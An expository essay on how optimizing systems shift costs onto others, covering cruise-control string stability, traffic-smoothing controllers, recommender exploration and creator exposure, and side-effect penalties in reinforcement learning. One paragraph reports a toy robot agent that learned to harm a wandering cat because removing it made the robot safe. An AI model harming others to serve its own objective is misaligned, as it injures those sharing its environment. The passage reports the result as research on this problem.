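The programs that book clinic appointments count at least patients' total waiting time. Adaptive cruise control, which most car models now offer, usually doesn't account for the people in the cars behind. The driver chooses a speed and a following gap. The system holds that speed on an open road. When the car catches up with a slower one, the system measures the distance by radar and brakes or accelerates to keep the gap. Makers usually define the gap in seconds, so the car leaves more room at higher speeds.

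Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, write that commercial systems focus mainly on safety and the driver's comfort, not on traffic as a whole. Passengers like gentle braking, but a car that reacts gently at first may have to slow down more later, which leaves the driver behind with a bigger slowdown.

### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose one car follows another with a one-second gap, and the car in front slows by 3 meters per second. A one-second gap is 3 meters shorter at the new speed, so the follower can let the distance shrink by that much. If the follower reacts so slowly that the distance shrinks by 5 meters, it has to drive more slowly than the car in front until it has regained the extra 2 meters. A third car behind it then faces a slowdown of more than 3 meters per second.

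A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from car to car. To check this, engineers consider a leader whose speed rises and falls in a regular wave. The follower's speed rises and falls at the same frequency, and the gain is the size of the follower's swings divided by the size of the leader's. Real disturbances mix many frequencies, so string stability requires a gain of at most 1 at every frequency.

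Even if every car has a gain of only 1.1, the swings are about 2.6 times as large after ten cars. Their variance grows by the square of that, or about 6.7 times. The variance of orders compounds in the same way along a supply chain.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use a simple model in which the following car's acceleration is

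k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(V − v)

Here s is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and V is the leader's. T is the time gap, and η is the distance the car would keep at a standstill. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. The gain at frequency ω is then

√[(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²)]

Requiring this to be at most 1 at every frequency leaves a short condition:

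k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A carmaker can meet the requirement by making the cruise control react more strongly or keep a longer gap. Stronger reactions make the ride less comfortable, and longer gaps let fewer cars use the road each hour.

A test behind a leader at constant speed won't reveal the problem, because in this model the following car always returns to its proper gap as long as k₁, k₂ and T are positive. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, call this local stability and explain that string stability is a stricter requirement. A car can seem fine to its passengers and still amplify every slow wave that reaches it.

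### Road tests of production cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makers: two sedans, a hybrid hatchback and four SUVs. With its cruise control on, each car followed a lead car that held a series of set speeds or briefly slowed by 6 to 20 mph. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles in total, and GPS receivers recorded both cars. The researchers then looked for the values of k₁, k₂, T and sensor delay that best reproduced each car's behavior.

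With those values, all seven systems were string unstable at both the closest and the longest gap settings. For the larger sedan at its closest setting, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and T was 0.82 seconds. The left side of the condition above is then about 0.6, far below the 2 needed for stability. The gain peaks at about 1.13, for waves with a period of about 40 seconds. Including the sensor delay of nearly a second raises the peak to about 1.28.

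The sedan's longest gap setting increased T to 2.05 seconds. That alone would have raised the figure from 0.6 to 1.6, but the car also reacted much less strongly at this setting, so the figure was only about 0.7. A driver who chose the longest gap to be considerate would still have amplified slow waves, though more weakly.

To check the result, the researchers lined up seven of these sedans behind a lead car at 50 mph, all at the closest setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each sedan slowed more than the car ahead of it, by an average of 23%. The last slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The fitted model had predicted a final slowdown of only 21 mph, so it may understate the instability.

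In this case, cruise control creates variance instead of moving it. The second car's speed varies more than the first's, the third's varies more than the second's, and no car's speed becomes steadier in exchange. Manufacturers are responsible for the tuning, and drivers usually make the effect worse by choosing a short gap.

These are 2018 cars, and Korbmacher and his coauthors review later tests. In 2020, researchers tested five cars from four makers on a track in Sweden. The cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, and the line was unstable. A 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary had the same result. These two are the newest track tests of unmodified production cars in the review, so they don't establish how cars sold in 2026 behave.

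Korbmacher and colleagues blame the instability on makers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the cruise control systems respond slowly. That is plausible, but makers don't publish their control software, so outsiders have to infer what the makers tuned it for.

It is also unclear whether cruise control is worse than human driving, which amplifies disturbances too. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the two, and warn that commercial systems might still do better than people. The review concludes that they often do worse. But the study it cites for this predicted the effect on traffic from the systems' measured reaction times, which were similar to those of human drivers.

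### One steady car among twenty

Human drivers can produce stop-and-go waves without any obstacle or lane change. Cars repeatedly slow down and speed up, and the slow patch travels backward along the road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, reproduced these waves with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 meters around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. In each of three runs, a wave appeared within three minutes.

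One car then began to drive differently. In the first run, a program held the car at a speed the researchers chose and slowed it only when safety required. In the second, a trained human driver tried to do the same. In the third, a program averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and kept it close to that average.

A car that drives at the average speed lets a gap open when the car ahead speeds up. When the car ahead slows down again, the gap absorbs the difference, and the cars behind don't have to brake.

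The table gives figures for all the cars together, first with the wave and then during the best period with the one car under control.

| Control of the one car | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Fuel (liters per 100 km) | Heavy braking (per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a chosen speed | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
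| Program that estimated the average | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Fuel use fell by 22% to 43% and heavy braking by at least 74%. Speed variance fell by 96% in the first run. The drivers had created this variance themselves, so it could disappear without being shifted onto anyone else. The trained driver's results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the driver's goal, with or without automation.

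The conditions were favorable. There was only one lane, so nobody could cut in, and the researchers had told the other drivers not to leave the gaps that would have smoothed the wave. Each run lasted ten minutes at most. When the researchers raised the controlled car's speed from 7.5 to 8 meters per second, slightly faster than the traffic, it kept catching up and having to slow down, and the wave returned.

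### A reward that includes other people's fuel

Stern and colleagues chose driving rules they expected to help the whole ring, but the rules contain no term for the other drivers. Later researchers put such a term into the objective and let a program learn to drive. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an early example, calls this "altruism".

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full reward for their controller. At each step, the reward is minus the sum of four costs:

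- 0.06 × the average fuel use of 25 cars, namely the controlled car and the 24 behind it
- 0.02 × the square of the controlled car's acceleration
- 0.6 if the gap to the car ahead is outside an allowed range
- 0.005 × that gap in seconds, unless the car is very close to the one ahead or almost stationary

Only the first cost includes other drivers, who make up 24 of the 25 cars in the average. The second is mostly for the comfort of the people in the controlled car, though smooth driving also saves fuel. The last two keep the car from following too closely or dropping too far back.

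On the road, the controller has no information about the cars behind it. It receives its own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and somewhat delayed data about traffic further along. The simulation used to train it does include following cars. In that simulation, the lead car repeats speeds recorded on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, followed by the controlled car and then 24 simulated human drivers, who amplify traffic waves at low speeds. The simulator calculates each car's fuel use, so the controller can learn which ways of driving tend to save fuel further back.

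This reward includes the followers' fuel but not their time, and adding one of their costs to an objective can make things worse for them if another is still missing. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, point out that stopping would use the least energy, which is one reason they penalize large gaps. A milder version of the problem appeared in their simulations of a clear road, where a controller meant for slow traffic cut fuel use by 25% to 29% but did so by lowering the average speed by 28% to 34%. They fixed this by using a different controller at high speeds, which left both speed and fuel use almost unchanged.

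Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller in simulations with 200 cars, 4% of them automated. When cars could change lanes, average miles per gallon rose by 6% to 15%, depending on the recording. The largest increase, 15.4%, came from a recording with many stop-and-go waves and means that cars used about 13% less fuel per mile.

The comparison was with simulated human driving, so it doesn't show how much of the saving depends on including other people's fuel in the reward. Steady driving also saves fuel for the car that does it, so a controller rewarded only for its own fuel economy would probably smooth traffic somewhat, just as some retailers would smooth their orders out of self-interest. Comparing a controller trained with the 24 followers in the reward to one trained without them would show how much difference including them makes.

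### The Interstate 24 test

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES ran 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A central server used live traffic data to suggest speeds, and a controller in each car combined these suggestions with data from the car's own sensors. Jang and colleagues deployed a learned controller that changed the speed and gap settings of the car's built-in cruise control. The test took place as equipment on a four-mile section of the highway began recording the path of every vehicle there.

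Before the test, the researchers simulated the final controller with 4% of cars automated. In a stop-and-go wave, it cut fuel use per mile by 17% to 23%, while average speed fell by about 2%. It saved about 3% of fuel at a bottleneck and none on a clear road. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how often stop-and-go waves occur.

Korbmacher and colleagues report that the learned controller improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves in the road test, but they don't give the size of the effect. A saving is harder to measure on an open highway than on a ring, because traffic changes from day to day and nobody can observe the same morning without the 100 cars.

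Fuel use was also harder to measure on the interstate. The researchers had recorded it from every car on the ring, but most vehicles on the interstate belonged to strangers. Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* that the project's energy results rely on models that estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and the slope of the road, so even a saving based on real traffic is partly calculated. They compared one such model with a real RAV4 on a test stand. They also mention an improvement of at least 10% in energy efficiency, but this was the project's goal, not a finding.

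Researchers are still developing these controllers. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) rewards a car for damping traffic waves and varies the car's weight, engine and tire grip, because a controller that works in one car may not work in another.

### Who would install it

The controlled car smooths traffic by leaving more room. Lichtlé and colleagues let its gap grow to 120 meters or six seconds, whichever is longer, before forcing it to accelerate. In their simulations, raising this limit saved more fuel but usually let fewer cars through.

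Other drivers can move into the gap. In the recording with the most waves, allowing lane changes reduced the improvement in miles per gallon from 20% to 15% with 4% of cars automated, and from 29% to 19% with 10%. But lane changes also partly filled space that would otherwise have gone unused. With 4% of cars automated and lane changes allowed, the number of cars getting through fell by only 5%.

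Each driver who cuts in puts the controlled car one place further back. If a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour, they pass two seconds apart on average, so even 20 such drivers would delay the controlled car by only 40 seconds. People may still dislike being cut in on. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake a car that also responds to the traffic behind it, but leaves lane changes and overtaking to future work.

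A bigger obstacle is how little of the benefit goes to the owner. Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller saves $20 of fuel a year for its owner and for each of the 24 drivers behind, and costs the owner $50 a year in equipment and lost time. It saves $500 of fuel in total, but the owner loses $30, so nobody buys one. Drivers would also rather have someone else install it. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quotes Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road, not just the automated vehicles".

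A company with many trucks on the same highway would keep more of the saving, because some of the vehicles behind each truck would be its own. Carmakers have shown some interest, and employees of General Motors, Nissan and Toyota coauthored Lee and Wang's account of the test. But a carmaker that adds larger gaps to its cruise control could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

A rule for all carmakers would remove that disadvantage. The researchers who tested ten cars in Hungary proposed requirements for string stability. A regulator could test whether a car amplifies the slowdowns of the car ahead, without having to measure anyone's fuel or time.

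A road authority has more reason than any single driver to care about everyone on the road, and it can act without changing the cars. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) uses learned controllers to set speed limits that change with traffic. Stern and colleagues note that the overhead signs for such limits are expensive and can affect traffic only where they are installed, whereas controlled cars move with the traffic.

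Cars that communicate could avoid much of the conflict between short gaps and stable traffic. In a 2014 study that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, a line of four cars was unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control but stable when the cars exchanged data by radio. Other tests of this approach used gaps as short as 0.6 seconds. But a car can exchange data only with nearby cars that have compatible equipment, so the first buyers would get very little for their money.

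## Recommender systems, creators and users

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or news stories to show each person, usually to maximize something like clicks or viewing time. It can't tell how well a new video will do without showing it to someone. That person may, without being asked, waste a minute on a bad video so that thousands of later viewers don't have to. The first people to buy cars that communicate would be in a similar position, because they would pay for something that mostly helps later buyers.

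### Who bears the cost of learning

Computer scientists call this exploration. Its opposite, exploitation, means showing whatever has done best so far. Epsilon-greedy is one of the simplest ways to combine them. The program keeps a running average of each option's results, such as clicks per showing. It usually shows the option with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all of them. If ε is 0.1 and there are ten videos, the current leader gets 91% of showings and each of the others gets 1%.

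Suppose the leader pleases 60% of viewers and each of the other nine pleases 40%. Exploration then reduces the number of pleased viewers by about two in every hundred. An objective that adds up everyone's clicks includes this loss but, like the clinics' total waiting time, doesn't reflect who bears it.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) applied three principles of research ethics to systems that experiment on their users: protect people's autonomy, minimize their risk and distribute that risk fairly. They set out to identify open questions, which they considered urgent because such experimentation was spreading to transportation and healthcare.

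Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat exploration as an externality that future users impose on the current one. They also ask whether one group's presence can make another group worse off. In their example, a program gives driving directions when it isn't known which of two bridges is faster. Ninety-five percent of users can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, one in twenty can use either bridge, and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

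The program uses LinUCB, which scores each option by the best result still plausible given the data, so it favors options with little data. When everyone uses the program, it quickly collects data on the top bridge and sends the few people with a choice over the bottom one. If only the minority used it, most of its data would be about the bottom bridge, and it would send those with a choice over the top one.

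If the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence therefore hurts the minority. Raghavan and colleagues measure this by regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Over T users, the minority's regret stays below a fixed limit when only the minority uses the program, but grows at least in proportion to √T when the majority uses it too. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority. No algorithm can match the better of these two arrangements in every case, because it can't reliably tell which bridge is faster.

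The loss in this example is tiny, though. The bridges differ by only 1/√T, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With a million users, about 2,500 people have a choice, and each loses at most 0.001 on a scale where a good trip scores 1 and a bad one 0. That comes to at most two or three more bad trips in total. The theorem shows that an algorithm can't always avoid harming the minority, but not that the harm is large.

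The problem nearly disappears if the data are diverse enough. Raghavan and colleagues add a little random variation to every feature of every option and prove that a greedy program, which always shows whatever looks best, then learns almost as well as any other. Its ordinary choices provide enough variety that it doesn't have to show anyone a worse-looking option in order to learn. A platform's owner would have to check whether its data are this diverse.

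Minimizing the total loss can also divide it unequally. Suppose a member of one group loses 1 unit by trying an uncertain option, a member of another group loses 2, and both groups benefit from the result. The plan with the lowest total loss assigns every trial to the first group. Baek and Farias (2021) prove in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that policies with the lowest possible total regret divide the loss in the least fair way, and use the most disadvantaged groups for exploration when they can.

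Their alternative uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains. A plan that leaves one group with almost no gain scores badly, however much the others benefit. They find that this adds little to total regret, and illustrate it with dosing of the blood thinner warfarin across races and age groups. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimizes the regret of the group with the most.

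People who arrive later can avoid most of the losses from exploration. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who can watch others' trials may keep their own regret below a fixed limit, however long they continue. The evidence for all of this is mainly mathematical, so it shows how exploration can burden some people more than others, but doesn't measure how much this happens on a platform like YouTube.

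### Equal exposure on average

Creators bear a different risk. Suppose two videos are equally good and the app has one slot at the top of the screen. If the app chooses between them at random with equal odds for each showing, each creator gets half of the attention on average, but all or none of it on any one showing. A creator's share of one showing has a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

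Over many showings, the luck may or may not average out. The table shows how many times each creator gets the slot in a day with 10,000 showings.

| How the app fills the slot | Mean for each creator | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same creator every time | 10,000 for one, 0 for the other | 0 |
| One coin toss per showing | 5,000 | 50 |
| In proportion to past showings, starting from one each | 5,000 | about 2,890 |
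| One coin toss for the whole day | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Strict alternation | 5,000 | 0 |

A feed that promotes whatever is already popular resembles the third row. A video with an early lead is shown more, which extends its lead, so two equally good videos can end the day with very different numbers of showings. Viewers don't benefit from this added variance, because the videos they see are equally good in every row. The app creates the variance and could remove it by showing the videos in turn.

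*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) develops a standard for rankings that addresses the first row. Items of equal relevance should get equal expected exposure, which is the average attention an item gets when the system answers the same request repeatedly. A fixed ranking always fails this standard because one item has to come first, but choosing at random among all the equally good orderings meets it.

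In one version of their measure, a user who looks at one item goes on to the next with probability γ. The top item then has an exposure of 1, the next γ, the one after that γ², and so on. If m items are equally relevant, each should get

(1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ))

With two items and γ at 0.5, the target is 0.75 units of attention for each creator. A fixed order gives one creator 1 and the other 0.5. A random order gives each creator either amount with equal probability, so the mean meets the target and the standard deviation is 0.25. Creators face less uncertainty than with a single slot because second place still brings some attention.

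Diaz and colleagues score a system by the squared difference between its expected exposures and the target exposures. If the average covers many days, tossing a coin each day to decide which of two creators gets the exposure scores as well as strictly alternating between them, although a creator who lives on the income would much prefer alternation. Later methods often have the same limitation. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a way to maximize usefulness to users while guaranteeing groups of creators a share of exposure, but the guarantee holds only on average over randomly drawn rankings.

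*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) proposes a method that calculates which rankings to use and how often, then puts them in a fixed schedule that spreads each one evenly over time. This extends the idea of taking turns to longer lists and unequal shares. The schedule removes the uncertainty that comes from choosing rankings at random, though it can't guarantee clicks.

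*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proves that requiring equal exposure in every ranking can sharply reduce users' benefit without increasing items' total exposure. Suppose Ann likes only cooking videos, Bob likes only football videos, and one creator makes each kind. If the app shows Ann and Bob their favorites, the two creators get equal exposure overall. If it had to show each viewer both creators equally, Ann and Bob would see the wrong video half the time, and neither creator would gain any exposure.

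### How volatile creators' reach is

The best measurements come from *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with 4.7 million on Bilibili, a Chinese platform where videos are longer. It covered videos uploaded in the same two weeks of summer 2024 and counted each one's views over its first seven days. Recommendations account for 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou.

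When each platform's videos were ranked by views, the ranks of a creator's own videos varied more on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, among popular and unpopular creators alike. On Bilibili, popular creators drew large audiences fairly consistently, and unpopular creators consistently drew small audiences.

Attention was also more concentrated on Kuaishou, where the top 0.1% of videos got 58.8% of all views, compared with 28.9% on Bilibili. On Kuaishou, 36% of videos had ten views or fewer. Moving up or down the ranking can therefore change audience size enormously.

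This doesn't prove that the recommender caused the volatility. Kuaishou's videos are shorter and cover different subjects, and a creator who posts quick clips from daily life may produce more uneven work. The app also plays videos automatically, so it counts views from people who would never have clicked.

Outsiders have trouble separating these causes even with detailed data. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, typically with 99 readings per video. It warns that play counts reflect both the algorithm's choices and the audience's reactions, and that separating the two would require the platform's logs.

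Evidence about income is weaker. EMARKETER's *Creators are increasing their income from alternative revenue streams* cites August 2024 data from Patreon in which 81% of creators on Instagram, 75% on TikTok and 70% on YouTube found their income unpredictable. Patreon sells creators a way to earn a monthly income from fans, so it benefits from this finding. Sponsors who come and go could also make income unpredictable, whatever the recommender does.

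*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) uses Patreon earnings to study inequality between creators, which is separate from volatility because a creator's income can be low but steady. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) argues that evaluators should examine how a recommender's effects are distributed among users and producers instead of relying on averages. To detect volatility, they would also have to follow the same creators over time.

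### Why a learning program may avoid variable options

Two creators of equal average quality may get unequal exposure, even on average, if one's results vary more. In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) prove that the epsilon-greedy algorithm can come to favor the steadier option, although its objective doesn't penalize variance.

This happens because the program collects less data about an option after bad luck. Suppose one option always pays 0, and another pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the variable option starts well, the program shows it often, and its observed average soon falls back toward zero. But after a bad start, the program rarely shows it again, so its average stays low.

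The size of the effect follows from the variable option's running total. Every draw averages zero, so the total does too. With ε at 0.1, the program shows the variable option in 95% of rounds when the total is above zero, so the total can move far from zero. When the total is below zero, the program shows the option in only 5% of rounds, so the total stays close to zero. To average zero, the total must therefore be below zero much more often than above it. In the long run, it is below zero about 81% of the time, and the program shows the variable option in about 22% of rounds instead of half.

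Haupt and Narayanan's theorem covers programs that gradually reduce ε to zero but never completely stop exploring. If the options with the highest average payoff include one whose payoff is constant, and the other options have symmetric, continuous distributions, the probability of choosing the constant option approaches 1. In simulations without a constant option, the program still favored the steadiest one, but less strongly. The bias can also temporarily outweigh a difference in average payoff. In one simulation, the program still chose the steady option more than half the time after 1,000 rounds, although the variable option was better on average.

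They propose two corrections. One divides each result by the square root of the probability that the program would choose that option at the time. This gives more weight to results from options the program is currently unlikely to choose. With enough exploration, the program then treats two equally good options equally, but the correction can fail when there is a third option. Dividing by the probability itself gives an unbiased estimate of each option's payoff, but in a simulation it made the program favor the variable option.

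The other correction adds a bonus to each option's average:

ρ√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the program has chosen the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. If the program neglects an option after a bad start, the option's bonus grows until the program chooses it again. This works for any number of equally good options if ρ is large enough. In the simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough, but 0.02 was too small.

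On a delivery app, one restaurant might always earn four stars while another earns three or five with equal probability. An uncorrected program would tend to send the second restaurant fewer customers. This would lower its average income and make that income depend on early luck, since a similar restaurant with a better first week could do well for some time. The owner could protect the business by taking fewer risks with the menu, even if customers enjoyed the experiments.

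Diners may prefer a reliable meal, and a recommender can reasonably take that into account. But epsilon-greedy would favor the steadier restaurant even if diners didn't care. It can also penalize suppliers for noise that has nothing to do with them. Haupt and Narayanan point out that a platform may have more accurate data about its own products than about its competitors', so epsilon-greedy would favor the platform's products without anyone intending it.

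They say that epsilon-greedy shares key features with modern recommenders, but their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, and a commercial system may behave differently. Correcting the bias also has a downside for users, because giving unlucky suppliers another chance means giving some users another uncertain recommendation. The bonus for neglected options is the same kind of optimism that sent drivers over the less-tested bridge.

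### Funds ranked by past returns

A ranking by recent results can reward variability. Suppose one investment fund returns 5% every year, and ten others each return 25% or −15% with equal probability, independently of one another. All eleven average 5%, but the steady fund tops the annual ranking only if all ten others have a bad year, which happens about once in a thousand years.

Feng, He and Wei (2025), in *Mitigating Moral Hazard in Delegated Investment through Recommendation Algorithms*, model how this affects a fund manager's choices. The manager secretly chooses what share of the fund to put in a risky asset and keeps it there for two periods. The manager is paid a fixed amount, and possibly a share of any gains, but doesn't share the losses. The inexperienced investors don't know how much risk suits them, and they see the fund only if a platform recommends it. The platform knows their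 risk aversion and can use the fund's first-period return to decide who gets a recommendation for the second period.

Feng and colleagues prove that the manager puts everything in the risky asset if a higher past return never reduces the share of investors who get the recommendation. The fee already encourages this, and such a recommendation rule does nothing to counter it.

The manager creates variance to earn a higher average fee, and the investors bear the losses. This isn't a transfer of variance in the strict sense, because the manager's own fee becomes more variable too. The recommendation rule determines whether the manager also loses customers by gambling.

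The proposed design stops recommending a fund whose return is too extreme for the risk it is supposed to take. In one of the paper's simulations, the risky asset loses 3, stays flat or gains 2, with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. Suppose the platform wants the manager to put half of the fund in this asset. The fund should then lose 1.5, stay flat or gain 1. If it loses 3 or gains 2, the manager must have put the whole fund in the risky asset, and the platform recommends the fund to nobody.

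The platform learns nothing from a flat period, however. With the simulation's figures for fees and the personal benefits of success, the manager expects 0.045 per investor from following the target and 0.087 from gambling everything. A 70% chance of escaping detection lowers the gamble's expected value to about 0.061, which is still more than the manager expects from following the target. To deter the gamble, the platform must recommend the fund to fewer than half as many investors after a flat period as after a gain of 1 or a loss of 1.5. Targets above about 69% need no such adjustment.

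The adjustment makes investors safer as a whole but leaves some worse off. After a flat period, some people whom the fund would suit don't hear about it. After other returns, the platform may recommend it to some of the most cautious investors, who are too risk-averse for it. They accept because they know only the average risk aversion of everyone who gets the recommendation.

In another simulation, the manager put everything in the risky asset when investors had no information, and 92% when they could see past returns. The algorithm reduced the risky share to about 52%. Investors who knew both the fund's record and their own risk aversion couldn't restrain the manager at all, because each declined only the offers that were bad for them personally, whereas the platform can commit in advance to withholding customers.

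That power weakens when investors can find the fund in a public ranking, because some will buy it without a recommendation. The design also depends on the platform putting investors first, which is less likely if fund managers pay it for customers. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hong and coauthors that links greater exposure in rating media to greater risk-taking. This supports their account of the incentive, but the case for their solution is theoretical.

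### What newcomers and later users gain

A recommender that never explored would show only videos with a good record, and new creators would have no way to build one. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) suggest that exploration can help newcomers without hurting users much. They consider an outcome fair if the creators of the best content get the most followers and income. In their theory and simulations, comparing new items in ordered pairs made fair outcomes much more likely and kept users just as satisfied.

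Volatile exposure can help creators as well. Chen and colleagues found that Kuaishou creators whose typical video ranked in the bottom half were more likely than their counterparts on Bilibili to have a video in the top 5%. They conclude that Kuaishou's recommender is fairer to ordinary creators. A hobbyist may welcome the better chance of a hit, but someone who depends on income from their videos could reasonably prefer a smaller, steadier audience.

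Whether a user gains from exploration depends largely on how often they come back. A person who watches a hundred videos a day sits through some experiments and benefits from many others, so the losses and gains may roughly even out. A patient who starts warfarin once could end up worse off from a trial that benefits only later patients. The argument that exploration helps future users is therefore much stronger for entertainment than for medicine.

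Platforms could measure much of this themselves by randomly assigning new videos to either a lottery or a fixed schedule with the same average exposure, then comparing how much creators' weekly reach varies and how satisfied viewers are. If viewers were equally satisfied and creators' reach was steadier under the schedule, the platform would have little reason to keep the lottery.

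## Learning agents that ignore others in their environment

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train programs for tasks in which each action changes what the program can do next. A robot that turns left, for example, ends up in a different part of the room. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. Training favors policies with a high expected return, which is the average total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

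The reward for the learned cruise controllers included other drivers' fuel, but the reward in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) leaves the other party out. A robot shares a small grid of squares with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns one point for every time step it keeps working, for up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot's run ends, and a harmed cat leaves the room.

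A robot trained on this reward harmed the cat more often than robots trained to give the cat some weight, and it survived more easily. The cat's random movements were the only danger in the room, so getting rid of the cat made the robot safe. The reward measured the robot's survival correctly, so this isn't reward hacking. It also isn't a variance transfer, because the cat suffers outright harm and not just a less predictable life.

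Amodei and colleagues described the general problem in 2016. They wrote that an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" about the other aspects. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes this passage.

### Penalties for side effects

A side effect is a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes, such as the loss of the cat. Designers can discourage side effects in general by subtracting a penalty for change:

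reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. The baseline can be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

Alamdari and colleagues describe how researchers developed this idea. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder for it to reach than they would be from a baseline state. Breaking a vase, for example, incurs a penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. In 2020, Turner and colleagues published attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that change the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Even randomly chosen goals prevented side effects in some simple problems, and a single automatically generated goal later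 worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment. Also in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues followed up on their earlier work by rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks.

All of these methods measure change by what the agent can still do. Suppose a robot leaves a key on a shelf that it can reach and a person can't. The robot has lost no abilities, so it receives little or no penalty. Similarly, a scheduling program that cancels a shift can still fill it later, so it keeps its options while the worker loses a day's pay.

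A penalty for change can also discourage improvements. Amodei and colleagues saw avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, and wrote that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

### Rewarding an agent for what others can achieve

Alamdari and colleagues instead put other people's prospects into the reward. In their basic model, one agent works alone until it finishes its task, and then others use the same environment. A value function V gives the expected return that someone could get from each state. When the agent finishes in state s′, its last reward is

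α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The symbol γ is the discount on later rewards, and P(V) is the probability that a given value function is the right one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to others' prospects, respectively. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

The agent doesn't need to know who will come next or what they'll want, because the value functions can represent different people or different goals that one person might have. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the next person needs a hammer and a 30% chance that they need a saw. Leaving the hammer by the door is worth 10 to someone who needs it and 0 to someone who needs the saw, for an average of 7. Leaving both tools halfway across the room is worth 6 to either person, so leaving the hammer by the door ranks higher under the formula.

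A worst-case version replaces the average with the lowest value that any possible value function gives. An agent using it would leave both tools halfway, because a worst case of 6 is better than a worst case of 0. Another version gives the agent no credit for raising a value above its starting level, so the agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains nothing by helping them.

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the differences with a doll that several agents will want to play with. If the first agent uses the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it shortens the longest walk. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would lengthen one agent's walk.

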